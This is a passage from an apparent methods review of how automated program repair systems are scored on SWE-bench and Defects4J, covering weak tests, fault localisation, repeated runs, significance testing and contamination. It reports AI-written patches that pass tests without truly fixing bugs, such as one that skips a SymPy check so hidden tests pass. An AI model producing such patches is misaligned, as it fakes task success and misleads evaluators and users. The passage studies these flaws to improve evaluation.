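A system can still pass a broken task. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on these 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark is sound, so the best system must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests probably account for some of those passes.

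### Tests that accept bad fixes

Wang and colleagues looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. They took the 877 passing patches from three systems, CodeStory (62.2% of tasks resolved), LearnByInteract (60.2%) and OpenHands (53.0%).

Wang and colleagues first ran all of the project's existing test files, because SWE-bench runs only those that the original pull request changed. They ignored tests of formatting conventions and tests that sometimes failed on the gold patch. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed at least one of the additional tests, which lowers the resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points. One was CodeStory's patch for django-13279, a task about an older format for storing session data. The patch made Django encode the data in a way that the existing decoding function could not handle. A developer test would have caught this, but it was in a file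 that SWE-bench does not run for that task.

Next, they used a language model to write new tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the system's patch, or the reverse. This exposed a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always a mistake, so they read 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour on which the patches differed.

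From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the resolve rates by about six percentage points. Their estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and the share would be close to 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong. Most of this uncertainty comes from vague issues, so a larger sample would not remove it.

Their example sympy-22714 shows how a wrong patch gets through. SymPy raises an error if someone creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. With automatic evaluation switched off, it raised the same error for ordinary coordinates, because the function `im`, which extracts the imaginary part, returned a value that Python treats as true whatever the input. The developers and CodeStory changed the check in different ways, shown here in simplified form:

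```python
# gold patch
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate:
    if any(im(c) for c in coords):
        raise ValueError(...)
```

The gold patch tests whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false error and passes the hidden tests, but in that mode SymPy now also accepts a point that has an imaginary coordinate. Like most of GenProg's patches, it makes the failing test pass by disabling functionality.

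#### Stronger tests

*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and reports that they exposed 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified as wrong (15.7%), and 170 of 599 on SWE-bench Lite (28.4%). These rates do not apply to whole leaderboard scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that UTBoost had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, and that its tests lowered the scores of the top four entries by just 0.6 to 1.2 points each.

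Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They had a language model write tests for untested code around the gold patch. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries that had passed the original tests. The leading entry's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

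Some of these rejections are open to argument. The task in django-10973 was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The gold patch converts the password with `str()`. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that leave out the conversion and still pass, because the original test only tries the password "secret". A new test with a password that isn't a string rejects them. A site that configured its password as a number would hit this bug. But as Yu and colleagues describe it, the issue asks for a refactoring and does not mention such passwords, so the new test comes close to having the same fault as the pylint task.

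Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this. They had a model rewrite tests that depended on details of the gold patch, and checked the tests against alternative patches that at least two of three models judged equivalent to the gold patch. This check works only if those judgments are correct. Added tests also pass or fail every patch, including the kind that Wang and colleagues left undecided, which may explain part of the gap between 11% and 19.8%.

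### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applies a different standard, whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

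The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

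That half is not comparable with the 11% and 19.8% above. Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to resolve the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality, such as verbosity or a style that does not fit the project. A patch whose only fault is poor code quality still counts as correct in a Defects4J paper. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

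METR's study also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. Only one issue had a rejected patch that a maintainer considered valid. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a model kept failing and judged whether those tasks were fair. METR judged whether the tests had wrongly rejected particular patches, many of which may have been wrong anyway. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be nearly one in five.

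### A grading procedure

The steps below put these findings in the order in which an evaluator would use them.

1. **Test the grader before running any model.** Run the grading tests several times on the buggy program and on the gold patch. The buggy program must fail every time and the gold patch must pass every time. Check that the tests compare the program's output with the expected output, since an exit code was not enough for GenProg. Exclude tasks that fail these checks and publish the list before producing any results.

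2. **Run the project's whole test suite on each patch.** Leave out tests of formatting, and repeat any failure on the gold patch to rule out an unreliable test. Wang and colleagues repeated theirs 20 times. On SWE-bench, give the official resolve rate as well, because readers will compare it with other published scores. On HumanEval-Java, use the extended tests from EvalRepair.

3. **Report the plausible count on every benchmark, with the number of attempts.** Say whether a bug counts when any attempt passes or only when the first one does. More attempts give a wrong patch more chances to get through a weak test.

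4. **On Defects4J and HumanEval-Java, report the correct count too.** Let a program find the AST matches, then have two people label the remaining plausible patches independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Hide which system wrote each patch. Allow "undecided" as a label and report how many patches received it.

5. **On SWE-bench, review patches by hand when the claim depends on it.** This applies to any claim that a system is useful in practice, and to close comparisons. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but by only 2.2 after Wang and colleagues removed every patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. If there are too many patches to read, draw a random sample from each system. Wang and colleagues' sample of 77 gave a margin of error of about nine points.

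6. **Read the failures as well.** Look for import errors and for names or requirements that the issue never mentions. Keep these tasks in the main total and give a second score without them for every system. An evaluator who drops only the tasks that their own system failed will raise its score unfairly.

7. **State the count, the total and the grade together.** For CodeStory, Wang and colleagues' figures would read: "311 of 500 tasks plausible under the official tests (62.2%), and 285 of 500 under the projects' full test suites (57.0%)." If nobody has reviewed the patches by hand, say so beside the score.

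## What the system is told, and how that changes the difficulty

Even with the same bugs and grading rule, the difficulty of a repair task can vary greatly with what the system is told. One evaluator might provide the faulty function with the faulty lines marked, while another provides a bug report and the whole project, leaving the system to find the faulty code. This search is called fault localisation. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, note that most evaluations of learned repair skip it by assuming "perfect" fault localisation, meaning that the evaluator takes the location from the gold patch and gives it to the system.

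### One model, with and without the location

Silva and colleagues measured the effect of that help by changing the input and keeping the base model fixed. To build their system, RepairLLaMA, they fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a code model from 2023, on 30,000 to 50,000 Java repairs, once for each of several ways of presenting a bug. Each version wrote ten candidate patches per bug. Newer models fix far more bugs, so RepairLLaMA's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between its versions is still useful.

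The system was given the location as a region, the shortest stretch of lines that contains everything the developers changed. The table gives the results on the 488 Defects4J bugs whose fix lies within one function.

| What the model received | What it had to write | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function with the region cut out, and the old lines in a comment | New lines for the region | 195 | 144 |
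| The function with comments around the region | New lines for the region | 198 | 139 |
| The function with the region cut out and not shown | New lines for the region | 153 | 102 |
| The function only | The whole function | 79 | 45 |
| The function only | A diff with three lines of context | 41 | 24 |
| The function only | A diff with one line of context | 12 | 3 |

Variants that weren't given the region fixed between 3 and 45 bugs correctly, while the best variant that had it fixed 144. Having to find the bug explains only part of that drop. The output format also changed, because a model that doesn't know the region can't return only the replacement lines, and the last three rows show that format alone can cut the score from 45 to 3.

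Output format still affects newer models, though much less. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of a set of human-written bugs in the ordinary setting and 62.2% when it had to answer with a patch. o4-mini fixed 66.1% and 55.1%, respectively.

The table also shows that the old lines are useful, since RepairLLaMA made 42 fewer correct repairs when they were hidden. But the original CodeLlama, before fine-tuning, fixed more bugs with the old lines hidden (83) than with them in a comment (69), a layout that its pretraining had not prepared it for. Using one prompt for every model may therefore accidentally favour some of them.

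Silva and colleagues argue that a region is a more realistic hint than a list of exact lines, because a program could try every region in a function. A function of N lines has N(N+1)/2 regions, and three quarters of the Defects4J functions have 861 regions or fewer. But at ten candidates per region, 861 regions mean 8,610 patches to test, and each one is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. The 144 repairs come from runs in which the model was given the right region.

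### The same input on three benchmarks

Silva and colleagues used the same input format on three Java benchmarks, so their results also show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Each bug lies within a single function, and the counts below are of correct repairs.

| System and input | Defects4J (488 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (162) | GitBug-Java (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairLLaMA, region given | 144 (30%) | 109 (67%) | 20 (22%) |
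| GPT-4, region given | 72 (15%) | 116 (72%) | 10 (11%) |
| RepairLLaMA variant, function only | 45 (9%) | 72 (44%) | 4 (4%) |

No system had to search a repository, so the gap between 67% and 30% comes from the code and the bugs. Function length is one likely cause. Based on the region counts, three quarters of the buggy functions have at most about 13 lines in HumanEval-Java, 41 in Defects4J and 130 in GitBug-Java. HumanEval-Java programs are also self-contained, whereas a function from a real project calls other code that the model may not see.

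Giving a system the bug's location also helps less when there is little code to search. Without the location, RepairLLaMA lost a third of its repairs on HumanEval-Java, more than two thirds on Defects4J and four fifths on GitBug-Java. A good HumanEval-Java score without the location is therefore weak evidence that a system can find bugs in longer functions.

GitBug-Java's bugs are newer than the training data of the models in this experiment, which may explain some of its difficulty. With only 90 bugs, the difference between 22% and 30% is too small to show whether GitBug-Java is harder.

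### Locations from a tool

Outside a benchmark there is no gold patch to show where the bug is, so a tool or the system itself has to find it. Campos and colleagues tested one such tool, FLACOCO, on 100 single-function Defects4J bugs. FLACOCO ranks functions by comparing which code the failing and passing tests run, and each model was given the three most suspicious functions. With these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a plausible patch on the first attempt for 2.8% of the bugs, compared with 19.0% when it was given the buggy function and 27.8% when the faulty lines were marked as well.

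Most of the loss came from the tool. Its three functions included the right one for only 28 of the 100 bugs, and the models couldn't look elsewhere. An agent that can open other files doesn't have this limit, so the 2.8% reflects a pipeline with a weak first step and is little evidence of how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds bugs.

Other studies report much smaller losses because they withhold less information. With GPT-3.5, *PracRepair* correctly fixed 139 bugs in Defects4J 1.2 when it was given the exact faulty statements and 105, about three quarters as many, when it was not. The literature describes both kinds of result as repair "without perfect fault localisation", but not knowing the exact faulty statement is a much milder handicap than not knowing the faulty function.

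Telling systems where the fault is can also hide differences between them. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, compared two repair methods on 640 faulty C++ programs from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. CodeCorrector analyses the program to find a repair direction before writing a patch, while ChatRepair converses with the model and gives it feedback on failed attempts. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2 with up to ten attempts, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests.

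| Location given | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lines | 295 | 292 |
| The block of code around them | 179 | 237 |
| None | 112 | 205 |

The two methods look equal when they are given the exact buggy lines, but ChatRepair fixes almost twice as many bugs as the other when neither is given a location. Equal published results under perfect localisation are therefore little help in choosing a system for bugs that nobody has located yet.

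### Locations in a whole repository

In SWE-bench, the most valuable location information is which file to edit. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under 61 combinations of context. The model always received the issue text and made one attempt, with no tools and no way to run tests.

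| Given in addition to the issue text | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 (3.6%) |
| The files that the gold patch edits | 281 (56.2%) |
| Those files, with the buggy lines listed | 282 (56.4%) |
| Those files, with the buggy functions and lines listed | 299 (59.8%) |
| All of that, with related files and functions chosen by a model | 317 (63.4%) |

The 3.6% is a floor, not the score of a system that has to search, since the model saw no code and could not look for any. The 63.4% is out of reach in practice because the model that chose the related files had the true files, functions and lines in its prompt.

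Once GPT-5-mini had the right files, giving it the exact lines as well let it solve one more task out of 500. On Defects4J, marking the lines had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by almost nine points. The lines probably helped more there because, in their basic prompt, Campos and colleagues told the model only that the function contained a bug, while a SWE-bench issue already describes what goes wrong.

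### Bug reports, failing tests and permission to run them

Campos and colleagues also tested adding a failing test's code and error message to the prompt, with the lines left unmarked. On the Java bugs, this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 45.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 15.0% to 48.5%. For all six models in this comparison, the failing test helped more on Java than the marked lines did. A Defects4J evaluation that supplies the function and the failing test is therefore much easier than one that supplies only the function, even though both might call their input "function-level".

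How much test results help depends on the bugs. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of human-written bugs with or without unit test results. On faulty programs written by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the test results raised its fix rate from 17.3% to 50.4%. Scores on HumanEval-Java's planted bugs may likewise understate how much tests help a system fix other kinds of bugs.

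How the evaluator arranges the information also affects the results. *BRIEF* tests this on all 835 Defects4J bugs with GPT-6-Luna and an agent called RepairAgent. The agent fixed 127 bugs correctly when it was given each bug's documentation, failing tests and nearby code directly. It fixed 216 when a model first turned the same material into a structured repair plan, and 256 when another call to the model checked and revised the plan. Two reports could therefore both state "documentation, tests and code supplied" even though one setup fixes twice as many bugs as the other.

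A system that can run the tests has a further advantage. *DebugRepair* adds print statements to the faulty function, runs the failing test and shows the model the printed values. On 483 single-function Defects4J bugs with the location given, GPT-5.5 alone fixed 269 correctly (56%) and had plausible patches for 379 (78%). With DebugRepair, these counts rose to 359 (74%) and 474 (98%). Under these conditions, the plausible count is now too close to the maximum to separate strong systems well.

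### The number of attempts

Campos and colleagues had each model write 15 patches per bug and calculated pass@1 and pass@5, the chances that one patch, or at least one of five, passes the tests. If c of the n patches for a bug pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 3 of 15 patches pass. Then pass@1 is 3/15, or 20%, and pass@5 is 1 − 792/3003, or 74%. The benchmark score is the average over all bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with the failing test was 45.3% at one attempt and 59.2% at five.

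The number of attempts per bug can reverse the measured effect of telling a system where the fault is. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ChatRepair's first attempt fixed 93 programs when it was told which block was faulty and 128 when it was given no location. After ten attempts, it had fixed 237 programs with the location and 205 without it.

Later attempts can also use different settings from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues gave several models 211 of the harder bugs, with ten attempts in a fast mode and then three in a slower reasoning mode for the bugs still unfixed. The reasoning attempts helped DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 75 fixes to 139, far more than GPT-5, which went from 175 to 178.

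Systems evaluated on Defects4J are allowed very different numbers of patches per bug. *Multi2Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits for eleven earlier systems, which range from one patch to 1,000. DebugRepair, with a limit of 32, counts a bug as correctly fixed if at least one of its plausible patches is correct, but a user would still have to pick out that patch. A SWE-bench resolve rate counts one final patch per task, so it also reflects the system's choice among its drafts.

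### Which bugs the evaluation keeps

Dropping the bugs that need changes in several functions raises a Defects4J score considerably. Hu and colleagues ran Multi2Fixer on all 835 bugs, so the results of that one run can be split into the 483 single-function bugs that many papers use and the 352 that those papers leave out.

| Model in Multi2Fixer | 483 single-function bugs | The other 352 | All 835 |
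|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 264 (55%) | 62 (18%) | 326 (39%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 335 (69%) | 85 (24%) | 420 (50%) |

These repairs are correct, and they change the comparison with DebugRepair. Going by the two abstracts, DebugRepair with GPT-5.5 fixed 74% of the bugs it was tested on, and Multi2Fixer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 50%. On single-function bugs alone, the rates are 74% and 69%. Multi2Fixer also fixed 85 bugs that DebugRepair's evaluation left out.

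Within a single function, by contrast, the number of separate edits no longer predicts difficulty well. Of DebugRepair's 483 bugs, 313 have a fix that is one continuous block of lines, and 170 have a fix in several places. Working on their own, GPT-3.5 fixed 34% of the one-block bugs and 22% of the others, while GPT-5.5 fixed 54% and 59%. Fixes that span functions or files remain a serious obstacle for the systems above, but the evidence for excluding multi-block bugs as too hard for models is out of date.

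Other recent papers select bugs differently. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) keeps 673 bugs whose fix lies in one file. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) keeps 90 bugs whose fix changes one to three lines, gives the model the method, and grades with only the tests that expose the bug, not the regression tests. Scores from that setup are not comparable with scores from the full benchmark.

Papers that give Defects4J the same label can therefore set very different tasks. *PAFT* (2026) and Li and colleagues treat it as a repository-scale benchmark, while Silva and colleagues treat it as 488 separate functions.

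| Study | Bugs attempted | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 488 | One function, with the buggy region |
| *DebugRepair* | 483 | One function, with the fault location and a failing test |
| *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* | 832 | Every function that the developers changed, with tests |
| *BRIEF* | 835 | A designated method, with documentation, failing tests and nearby code |
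| Hu and colleagues | 835 | The faulty functions, failing tests and tools for browsing the project |
| Li and colleagues | 835 | Failing tests, with no issue text |

Even Hu and colleagues' system, which attempts all 835 bugs and has to coordinate edits across files, does not have to find the faulty functions.

### Conditions that a report must state

- The benchmark version, the number of bugs attempted and the rule for keeping them, with a published list of their identifiers. If the system attempted the whole benchmark, give the score on the single-function subset too.
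- The location supplied: none, file, function, region or exact lines. Say whether it came from the gold patch or from a tool, and for a tool, how often the right place was among its suggestions.
- The description of the fault: issue text, the code of a failing test, its error message, or nothing beyond the statement that a bug exists.
- Any other material in the prompt, such as documentation or nearby code, with the full prompt in an appendix.
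- Whether the system can read the rest of the project, whether it can run tests, and whether those tests are the ones that grade its patch.
- The form of the answer: a whole function, replacement lines or a diff.
- The maximum number of complete patches per bug, the rule for stopping, and whether the system itself selects the patch that counts.
- The exact model version and its reasoning setting, including any change of setting between attempts.

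## How large a difference between two systems has to be

If two systems get the same bugs, information and number of attempts, and one scores 40% while the other scores 38%, the gap may still be luck. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so a system can solve different tasks each time it runs. A benchmark also contains only a small sample of the bugs a system could face, and the lower-scoring system might do better on a different sample.

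### Running the same system again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much a score varies when the same system is run repeatedly. The study combined three openly available models with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

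With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same system would therefore differ by at least 3 points about one time in six.

Evaluators often try to remove this randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that this did not reduce the variation in any of their set-ups. At temperature zero the standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six were above 1.5. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. With the simpler scaffold, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

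A small change early in a run can decide the outcome. In two runs on a Django task at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues make three recommendations:

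- Run each system several times and report the average.
- Choose the number of runs from the size of the gain you want to detect.
- Report pass@k and pass^k beside pass@1. Pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of k attempts. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5%.

For the number of runs, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a convenient approximation:

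runs per system = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)²

An 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold requires 16 × (standard deviation)² / (gap)² runs of each system. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 16 × 2.25 / 4 = 9 runs of each system and a 1-point gap takes 36, the same numbers Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at. A 5-point gap takes only two.

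### A small sample of bugs

Repeated runs give a more exact score on the benchmark's own tasks, but most readers want to know how the system would do on other bugs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's score on the larger set. The margin is widest at a score of 50%.

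| Benchmark | Tasks | 95% margin near a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | ±7.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| Defects4J 2.0 | 835 | ±3.4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. An evaluation on only the 488 single-function bugs in Defects4J has about the same margin as SWE-bench Verified.

For a single run, these margins already include run-to-run noise, so adding it again would count it twice. Repeating the runs can reduce only that part of the margin. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times under each of two prompts on 99 LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23%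 at most.

Repeating runs can help more with agents, whose runs are longer. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and a standard error of about 2.1 points, so averaging over unlimited runs would narrow its confidence interval by roughly 30%, about as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

Evaluators who repeat runs also should not count each run as a new task. Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results but still cover only 99 problems. Zhou and colleagues found that treating the 495 results as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) avoids this by averaging the runs for each task before comparing systems across tasks.

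### Tasks from the same project

The formula above also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when many come from one project. Tasks from Django share code, conventions and a test runner, so one weakness in a system can make it fail many of them. The 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified provide less information than 231 unrelated bugs would. Defects4J has the same problem. Li and colleagues report that BoostAPR fixed 32.8% of the bugs in Commons Lang but 18.8% of those in the Closure compiler.

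Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results within each group. In Miller's examples from other kinds of test, such as several questions about one passage of text, this made the standard error up to three times as large. For SWE-bench Verified, the size of the correction would depend on the system.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, rescored 134 SWE-bench Verified entries so that each of the 12 projects counted equally. Scores moved by up to 12.0 points. Two entries had tied for first place at 79.2%. One of them dropped to 76.8%, and an entry that had scored 78.8% took the lead with 78.0%. Equal weighting has its own drawback, because the two seaborn tasks then count as much as all 231 from Django.

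An evaluator can also check whether a gain appears in most projects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports a 17.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 11 projects. The score rose in six projects and did not change in the other five. A test that counts only the direction of change in each project gave p = 0.0625 after a correction for multiple tests, slightly above the 5% threshold. The 95% interval, which reflects the size of the gains and accounts for the grouping of tasks by project, was 9.6 to 20.1 points. The gain is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if every task came from a different project.

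### SWE-Doctor on 50 Go tasks

In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an agent that writes tests to reproduce a reported bug, runs them under a debugger and uses what it observes to guide the patch. They developed it for Python. To test whether the method works in another language, they swapped in a Go debugger and ran the agent on 50 randomly chosen Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model.

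| System | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Doctor | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 16 of 50 | 32% | 21% to 46% |
| live-SWE-agent | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |

The Wilson intervals here, a version of the calculation above that works better for small samples, overlap almost completely. This overlap does not rule out a real difference. All three systems attempted the same 50 tasks, and a hard task is usually hard for every system, so a task-by-task comparison is more sensitive than comparing the intervals.

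The usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the p-value is the chance that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

At best, SWE-Doctor solved all 16 tasks that mini-SWE-agent solved, plus two more. If the systems were equally good, each of those two tasks would be equally likely to favor either system, and both would favor the same one half the time, so p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Against live-SWE-agent, the best case is three extra tasks, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Any other pattern that produces the same scores gives a higher p-value, so neither lead can be statistically significant.

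*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows that this test needs at least six disagreements, all in favor of the same system, to give a p-value below 0.05. Six tasks are 12 percentage points on a 50-task test, 15 on QuixBugs, 3.7 on HumanEval-Java and 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Real systems usually disagree in both directions, so the difference usually has to be larger than this.

Scores also vary from run to run. Guo and colleagues ran the three agents five times on 50 Python tasks, with a different model, and found standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points. If the Go results vary as much, the difference between single runs of SWE-Doctor and mini-SWE-agent would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, not much less than the 4-point lead.

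Guo and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro because SWE-Doctor's advantage on Python was smallest with that model, and they argued that a gain with it would be stronger evidence. But a smaller expected gain takes a larger sample to detect. On SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks, SWE-Doctor led mini-SWE-agent by only 1.0 point with this model, far too small a difference to detect with 50 tasks. The Go result shows that the method can run on Go after a change of debugger, but it is compatible with an advantage over the other agents, no advantage, or a modest disadvantage. The evidence for Python is much better because SWE-Doctor came first in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

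### Checking BoostAPR's paired test

Li and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether BoostAPR's line-by-line credit improves its score on SWE-bench Verified. In one of their training runs, the version with this credit solved 30 tasks that the version without it failed, and failed 18 that the version without it solved. Both versions had the same outcome on the remaining 452 tasks. The net gain is 12 tasks, or 2.4 percentage points, for which they report p = 0.049.

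For this many disagreements, the standard formula is

(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

The result has to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. A value of 3.0 gives a two-sided p of about 0.083, or 0.11 with the exact coin-toss calculation. A one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of an improvement, gives 0.042 with the formula and 0.056 with the exact calculation. None of these matches the reported 0.049.

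By the same formula, a lead has to exceed about 1.96 × √(number of disagreements) for its 95% interval to exclude zero. With 48 disagreements the threshold is 13.6 tasks, so a net gain of 12 is slightly too small. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to +5.1 points. An improvement is more likely than not, but this one comparison doesn't settle whether the component helps.

Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training both versions three times, with a different random seed each time. The version without line-by-line credit averaged 38.3% (with a spread of ±0.3 points), and the full system averaged 40.7% (±0.5). The 2.4-point lead is several times larger than either spread, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

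They also ran a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the 500, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the gain each time. They report p = 0.012 and a 95% interval of +1.2 to +3.6 points. These figures don't match well, because an interval that narrow would normally come with a p-value of about 0.0001, and p = 0.012 would go with an interval of roughly +0.5 to +4.3. Both intervals exclude zero, so the three-seed results support a small real gain on these tasks. However, all three seeds used the same 500 tasks, so extra seeds can't show whether the gain would hold on a different mix of projects.

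The details of the test matter for a claim that one component adds two or three points, but they matter little for BoostAPR's overall improvement over its base model, which is 22.9 points and far larger than the noise.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Readers can easily mistake very small gaps on a leaderboard for a real ranking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The median gap between neighbouring entries was one task. The median number of tasks that only one of the two solved was 61, and with that many disagreements, a significant difference would require a lead of about 15 tasks. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs.

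The top ten entries on Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks can distinguish any of them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that separating a typical pair of neighbouring entries near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. A smaller benchmark could work if it had more tasks on which one strong system succeeds and another fails.

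Testing many pairs also produces false positives, because about one in twenty comparisons between equally good systems will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Of the 435 pairs among the top 30 systems, 194 differed significantly before correcting for the number of tests and only 41 afterwards. An evaluator comparing several systems should therefore name the main comparison in advance or apply such a correction. Two systems without a significant difference may still differ by an amount too small for the benchmark to detect.

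## Checking whether the model has seen the answers

A system can outperform others by far more than chance would explain, partly because its model memorized the fixes. The fixes in Defects4J and SWE-bench Verified were public before anyone assembled the benchmarks, so a model may have read them in training. The presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in training data is called contamination. Whether it inflates a score depends on how much the model retained, which no single check can establish. The checks below start with the easiest to run.

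### Searching the training data

If the developers published their training data, an evaluator can look for the benchmark in it. Jiang and colleagues did this and found the whole Defects4J repository in Google's BigQuery collection. They still thought contamination mattered less for repair than for other tasks, because they expected a model to have seen the buggy code or the fixed code but not both together. This is weak reassurance, because a model that remembers the fixed function can write it out without having seen the buggy one, and the Defects4J repository stores each fix as a diff anyway.

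In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) looked for each benchmark's projects in The Stack, a large public collection of openly licensed code that several developers have used for pretraining. The table gives the share of projects they found.

| Benchmark | The Stack 1.0 | The Stack 2.0 | The Stack 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
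| SWE-bench Lite | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 42.6% | 38.9% |

A collection can include a project but not the fix, if its copy of the project predates the repair. Wu, He and colleagues (2026, *BenchChecker*) therefore searched for the fixes themselves in The Stack v2, which has code up to September 2023. They found 78.9% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes and 71.8% of the Defects4J ones. The shares are high because a fix usually stays in the code, so a recent copy of Django contains most of the repairs its developers ever made.

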